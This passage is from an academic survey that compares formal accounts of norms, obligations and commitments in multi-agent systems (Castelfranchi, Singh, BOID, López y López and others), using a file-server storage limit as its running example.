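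One can make these additions without giving up sanctions. *The Nature of Authority* includes both a threat and a claim of right among the defining properties of an authoritative order, and the claim must rest on a system that its subjects acquiesce in. Himma argues that citizens' legal obligations consist in the state's *authorising* coercion against those who do not comply, while keeping a version of Hart's account for officials. The file server would then need one more clause, which the robber does not satisfy, stating that the community has authorised n to exclude members for exceeding the limit. This clause would not explain the top authority's duties, which would need a separate account, as officials' duties do in Himma's theory.

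### Adopting a norm for a reason of one's own

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum start from the bearer's side and ask when an autonomous agent would adopt somebody else's norm as a goal. In their account, which Boella and van der Torre discuss in their paper on norm negotiation, the agent must first recognise the norm. If the norm does not derive from one the agent already recognises, the agent considers whether the issuer is entitled to issue norms. It also considers the issuer's motives. It need not know what the norm is for, but it must not believe that the norm serves only the issuer's private interest. The robber's demand fails both tests, because the robber is not entitled to issue norms and the demand serves only his private interest.

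Recognising a norm does not yet give the agent a reason to follow it. The agent accepts the norm only if it sees this as a way to achieve one of its own goals. With letters changed to fit the file server, the formula is:

BEL<sub>a</sub>(O<sub>nX</sub>(x) ∧ INSTR(OBT<sub>X</sub>(x), p) ∧ GOAL<sub>a</sub>(p | t)) ⊃ N-GOAL<sub>a</sub>(OBT<sub>X</sub>(x) | GOAL<sub>a</sub>(p | t) ∧ t)

Here X is the set of members, and x means that each of them stores at most 1 GB. The parts of the formula are:

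- O<sub>nX</sub>(x): n has obliged the members to see to it that x.
- OBT<sub>X</sub>(x): the members all fulfil this norm.
- INSTR(OBT<sub>X</sub>(x), p): their fulfilling it is a means to p.
- GOAL<sub>a</sub>(p | t): a has the goal p in situation t.
- N-GOAL<sub>a</sub>: a has a *normative* goal, which it has taken from a norm.

Suppose p is "the server stays fast" and t is "a is working on a project". If a believes that n has imposed the limit, that general compliance will keep the server fast, and that a has the goal of keeping it fast during projects, then a forms the goal that the members comply. This goal covers everyone in X, so another member who stores 3 GB frustrates it. Agent a then has a reason to complain to the offender or report it to n. The six clauses do not provide this reason.

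The formula does not quite match the principle it is meant to express. Under the principle, an agent accepts a norm *only if* doing so serves one of its goals, but the formula has the agent accept a norm *whenever* its conditions hold. It therefore doesn't rule out an agent that also accepts norms that serve none of its goals. A designer who wants both directions would have to add the converse.

In a stronger version, a believes that x itself serves p. For example, a may find that a small folder is easier to search. It then makes the limit its own goal, and would have a reason to keep its folder small even if n repealed the rule.

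An agent may accept a norm to avoid punishment or to promote a value it holds. The sanction can therefore explain why a accepts the limit, but the limit can be a norm without a sanction. *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing* (Castelfranchi, 2013) stresses that norms are meant not only to block options or change their expected rewards, but also to give agents new goals. A selfish member that predicts n's response never acquires the goal of keeping within 1 GB, and only concludes that the response would outweigh the benefit of storing more.

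This account is incomplete as a definition of obligation because its formula uses O<sub>nX</sub>(x) without explaining it. Conte and colleagues say that a social norm needs general recognition, but that at the legal level it is enough for people to recognise the authority and for the authority to have issued the norm correctly. A member that sees no benefit in the limit may therefore be bound by it without having accepted it.

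Boella and van der Torre replace individual acceptance with a test for the whole group. The group accepts a norm if it is *stable*, meaning that agents will act on it, and *effective*, meaning that compliance achieves what they wanted. They illustrate the idea with social laws, which restrict the strategies open to the players of a game. A law is *quasi-stable* if it guarantees each player some agreed minimum payoff and nobody gains by breaking it while the other player conforms. Suppose two members share a disk and have these payoffs:

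| | Other member stores little | Other member stores a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **a stores little** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **a stores a lot** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A law requiring both agents to store little guarantees each a payoff of 3. But agent a would get 4 by breaking it while the other conforms, so the law is not quasi-stable. A sanction that reduces an offender's payoff by 2 would lower this 4 to 2 and make the law quasi-stable. Here the sanction helps the group keep to a law whose content is already fixed.

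### Duties owed to somebody

If agent a promises agent n to host the community's archive for a month, a owes this to n, and n can release a from the promise. Standard deontic logic cannot express this. In 1995, Herrestad and Krogh proposed analysing such a *directed obligation* into two conditions. The bearer is obliged to do the act, and the counterparty, to whom the bearer owes it, prefers that the bearer do it.

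Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, objects to the second part. A creditor usually wants what it is owed, but Singh regards this as a fact about how agents use commitments, not about what commitments are. By analogy, people seldom assert a truth unless somebody doubts it, but it would be silly to define truth so that a sentence is true only if someone believes it is false. Singh also notes that the stronger definition of obligation made the definition of permission too weak, so Herrestad and Krogh had to add another preference to repair it.

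Singh's alternative is a relation with four places:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x is committed to the creditor y, in the context of the group G, to bring about p. In the example, the debtor is a, the creditor is n, the group is the community, and p is "the archive stays online this month". The group supplies the rules that apply and settles disputes. Agents can perform six operations on a commitment:

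| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | usually the debtor, by a promise or by taking on a role | a signs up as a host |
| Discharge | the debtor, by bringing p about | a keeps the archive online all month |
| Cancel | the debtor, if the group's policies allow | a gives a week's notice and stops |
| Release | the creditor or the group | n no longer needs the archive and lets a off |
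| Delegate | the new debtor or the group | another member takes over the hosting |
| Assign | the creditor, if authorised, or the group | n transfers its claim to a second server |

So member *a* cannot simply pass its duty to another member that does not want it, although the group can. Tan and Thoen's *Modeling the Dynamics of Transferable Obligations in Business Procedures* combines deontic logic with a logic of action to model transfers of obligations in international trade.

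The 1 GB limit can take two forms in Singh's notation. If a owes it to the server n, it is C(a, n, G, x), and n can release a. If a owes it to the community G, it is C(a, G, G, x), with the community as both creditor and context. Singh defines "ought" the second way and adds that the debtor cannot cancel the commitment. Nobody can delegate or assign it either, but the community can still release a.

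Singh can also explain why the server may set limits and the robber may not. An agent has *power* over another if the group is committed to changing the other's commitments at the agent's request. The community is committed to imposing storage limits on members when n asks. No group has such a commitment to the robber, and the clerk has no prior commitment to do as the robber says.

In Singh's account, a commitment does not require particular beliefs or desires. In his example, a professor who offers a student a research assistantship is committed as soon as the letter is in the post. If the letter gets lost, the professor can get out of the commitment, but only because the student and the university do not know about it. Castelfranchi, by contrast, requires the creditor to want the result and both parties to know this. Singh's approach suits open systems, where agents can inspect messages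 but not each other's minds. However, it offers little explanation of why an agent would keep its word, and the 1999 paper leaves a formal semantics to later work.

Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, connect directed obligations with motivation. They attach a creditor c and a target t to the obligation operator O, meaning that the target must achieve a result for the creditor before a deadline. The obligation expresses only the creditor's preference for courses of events with fewer violations, and the target may have no interest in complying.

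Their example is a student who wants to keep a library book for two weeks, although the library requires it back after one. The student cares most about not paying a fine. If nobody has to impose one, there are two equilibria, and the student returns the book on time in only one of them. If the library obliges a finance agent to fine latecomers, only that equilibrium remains. The student has the same duty to the library in both cases, but the finance agent's additional duty changes the student's behaviour.

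Directed obligations are easiest to write for named individuals. *Reasoning with rules and rights* extends standard deontic logic to quantify over both bearers and counterparties. Its abstract gives the example that every driver must give way to a driver coming from the right. The same method could express that every member owes it to every other member to stay within 1 GB.

### Obligation as a basic attitude

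In the BOID architecture, agent a is under an obligation if one of its obligation rules, such as member → x, applies, whether or not the agent expects a sanction. The architecture does not define obligation in terms of anything else.

This treatment does not specify how a rule becomes one of a's obligations. A programmer could enter the robber's order as an obligation, and the architecture would handle it the same way as the storage limit. BOID therefore needs a separate test for admitting obligations, such as Conte and colleagues' test of whether the issuer is entitled to issue them.

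BOID's way of resolving conflicts resembles Joseph Raz's theory in legal philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Raz holds that an obligation is a reason to act combined with a second-order reason to disregard some of the reasons against acting. In a social BOID agent, an obligation overrules a conflicting desire however strong the desire is. But Raz treats this priority as a feature of obligations themselves, whereas in BOID it depends on the agent's type. In their 2026 work on disobedience, Slavkovik and colleagues add up the weights of reasons for and against each option and give obligations no such priority.

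*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, separates obligations from norms. An agent has obligations to particular others, and these usually carry penalties, while norms belong to a group and are more stable. In the paper's example, a software agent has to buy one book but has accidentally committed itself to three sellers. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10. Failing to pay on eBay damages the agent's public reputation, while failing to order from a broker called El Cheapo damages its reputation only with that broker.

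| Seller the agent pays | Price | Total with cancellation fee | What favours this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $40 | the penalties for breaking the other obligations |
| eBay | $35 | $45 | the norm that public commitments come first |
| El Cheapo | $28 | $38 | the desire to spend as little as possible |

All three totals are within the owner's $50 budget, so cost alone does not rule any of them out. Dignum and colleagues propose settling such conflicts with preference orderings, though they accept that the general problem is difficult. The right choice also depends on whether the owner is likely to use eBay or El Cheapo again. If not, the obligation to Amazon may prevail.

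Successors to BOID use *defeasible logic*, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless an applicable rule for the opposite conclusion defeats it. A superiority relation determines which rule is stronger, and if neither is, the logic draws neither conclusion. This allows finer distinctions than ranking all obligations against all desires. Suppose a has these three rules:

- r₁: member ⇒ x, an obligation
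- r₂: large backup ⇒ ∼x, a desire
- r₃: new films ⇒ ∼x, a desire

If r₂ is superior to r₁ and r₁ to r₃, agent a will exceed the limit for a backup but not for films. An ordering of whole components cannot represent this agent, because it would have to rank desires both above and below obligations.

### A norm as a record with fields

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2006), in *A normative framework for agent-based systems*, wanted one format for every kind of norm, written in a specification language that programmers can translate into code. Each norm is a record with seven fields:

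| Field | The storage limit |
|---|---|
| Normative goals | each addressee stores at most 1 GB |
| Addressees | all members |
| Beneficiaries | all members |
| Context | the server is in operation |
| Exceptions | n has authorised a large backup |
| Rewards | none |
| Punishments | exclusion |

The goals, addressees and context must not be empty, but the other fields may be. A norm without punishments is therefore still a norm. (The text also requires that the context and the exceptions have nothing in common. The printed formula states the opposite, so anyone translating it into code should follow the text.)

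Agents called defenders punish offenders under a separate *enforcement norm* addressed to them. One norm enforces another if it comes into force when somebody violates the other and its goals include all the other's punishments. For the server, the enforcement norm would require n to exclude any member that exceeds 1 GB. If a norm has no enforcement norm, nobody is entitled to punish those who break it. *Legislation norms* permit certain agents to issue and abolish norms, so the framework, unlike the six clauses, has a place for rules about issuers.

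The definition of enforcement is too loose. López y López and colleagues want it to limit what defenders may do, but it requires only that the defenders' goals *include* the listed punishments. An enforcement norm could therefore require the defender n to exclude the offender a and also publish a's private files, even though the original norm listed only exclusion. And if a norm lists no punishments, any norm that its violation triggers counts as enforcing it, even a duty on the offender to delete the excess. Both problems would be solved by requiring the original norm to list at least one punishment and the defenders' goals to match the list exactly.

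A norm's addressees do not automatically adopt it. Agent a adopts the limit if it sees that it is an addressee, has not already adopted the norm, recognises the issuer as an authority, and has reasons to stay in the community. It then decides separately whether to comply. One of the available strategies, called *pressured*, has four cases:

| | Punishment would hinder a's goals | Punishment would not hinder a's goals |
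|---|---|---|
| **Complying hinders none of a's goals** | complies | rejects the norm |
| **Complying hinders some of a's goals** | complies if the punishment would hinder more important goals | rejects the norm |

A pressured agent rejects every norm that carries no punishment, even one it would lose nothing by following. If agent a needs only half a gigabyte and is about to leave the community, it rejects the limit but still stays within it. A pressured agent also ignores the chance of detection. With a backup worth 10 and membership worth 30, a complies even if it knows that n's counter is broken, whereas a selfish member that calculates the risk would not.

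### The five accounts compared

The accounts answer some practical questions differently:

| Account | Whose attitudes does it require? | Does an unenforced norm bind? | Can a be bound without knowing it? | Who may waive the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clauses | n's goals and desires, and a's dislike of the sanction | yes, if n still has the goal of enforcing it | yes, if n's attitudes are public; no, in the early version based on a's beliefs | n, by changing its goals |
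| Norm acceptance | general recognition; for acceptance, a's beliefs and goals as well | yes | yes, at the legal level, but a has not accepted the norm | not specified |
| Commitments | nobody's | yes | yes | the creditor or the group |
| BOID | a's own obligation rules | yes | no | not specified |
| Norm as a record | nobody's for the norm to exist; a's beliefs for adoption | yes | yes | legislators, by abolishing the norm |

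Suppose the server's operator deletes the code that excludes offenders, has no plan to replace it, and leaves the limit on the website. The obligation then ends under the six clauses, because n no longer aims to exclude anyone, but it can continue under the other accounts. The six clauses are more useful to a selfish member that wants to know what will happen to it. But members who have organised their own storage around the limit would probably say that a heavy user is still breaking the rules, and this can be true under the other accounts.

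Whether an agent knows about a limit matters most when the agent exceeds it. Suppose a has never seen the limit and stores 1.5 GB. A BOID agent without the corresponding rule has no obligation, so BOID describes a's reasoning correctly but cannot represent n's complaint. Singh's account can represent the complaint, because a took on the commitment when it took on the role of member. The record format most clearly separates whether a norm applies to a from how a reasons, because a can be an addressee of a norm that it has not adopted.

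Philosophers disagree about whether norms depend on attitudes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) observe that recent accounts of social norms appeal to attitudes, such as expectations and preferences, or to practices of conforming. They propose an account based on communication instead. Their account is closer to Singh's than to the six clauses, and it would suit software because a system can log what its agents communicate but usually cannot verify what they want.

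The accounts also differ over who can excuse a. Suppose n lets a store 3 GB for a weekend, and another member, who needs the space, objects. Under the six clauses only n's goals matter, so the objection has no effect unless n cares about it. In López y López and colleagues' framework, the other member is a beneficiary, but this gives it no say over exceptions. In Singh's, the answer depends on the creditor, the party to whom a owes the limit. If n is the creditor, its consent is enough, but if the community is, n can release a only if the community has given n that power.
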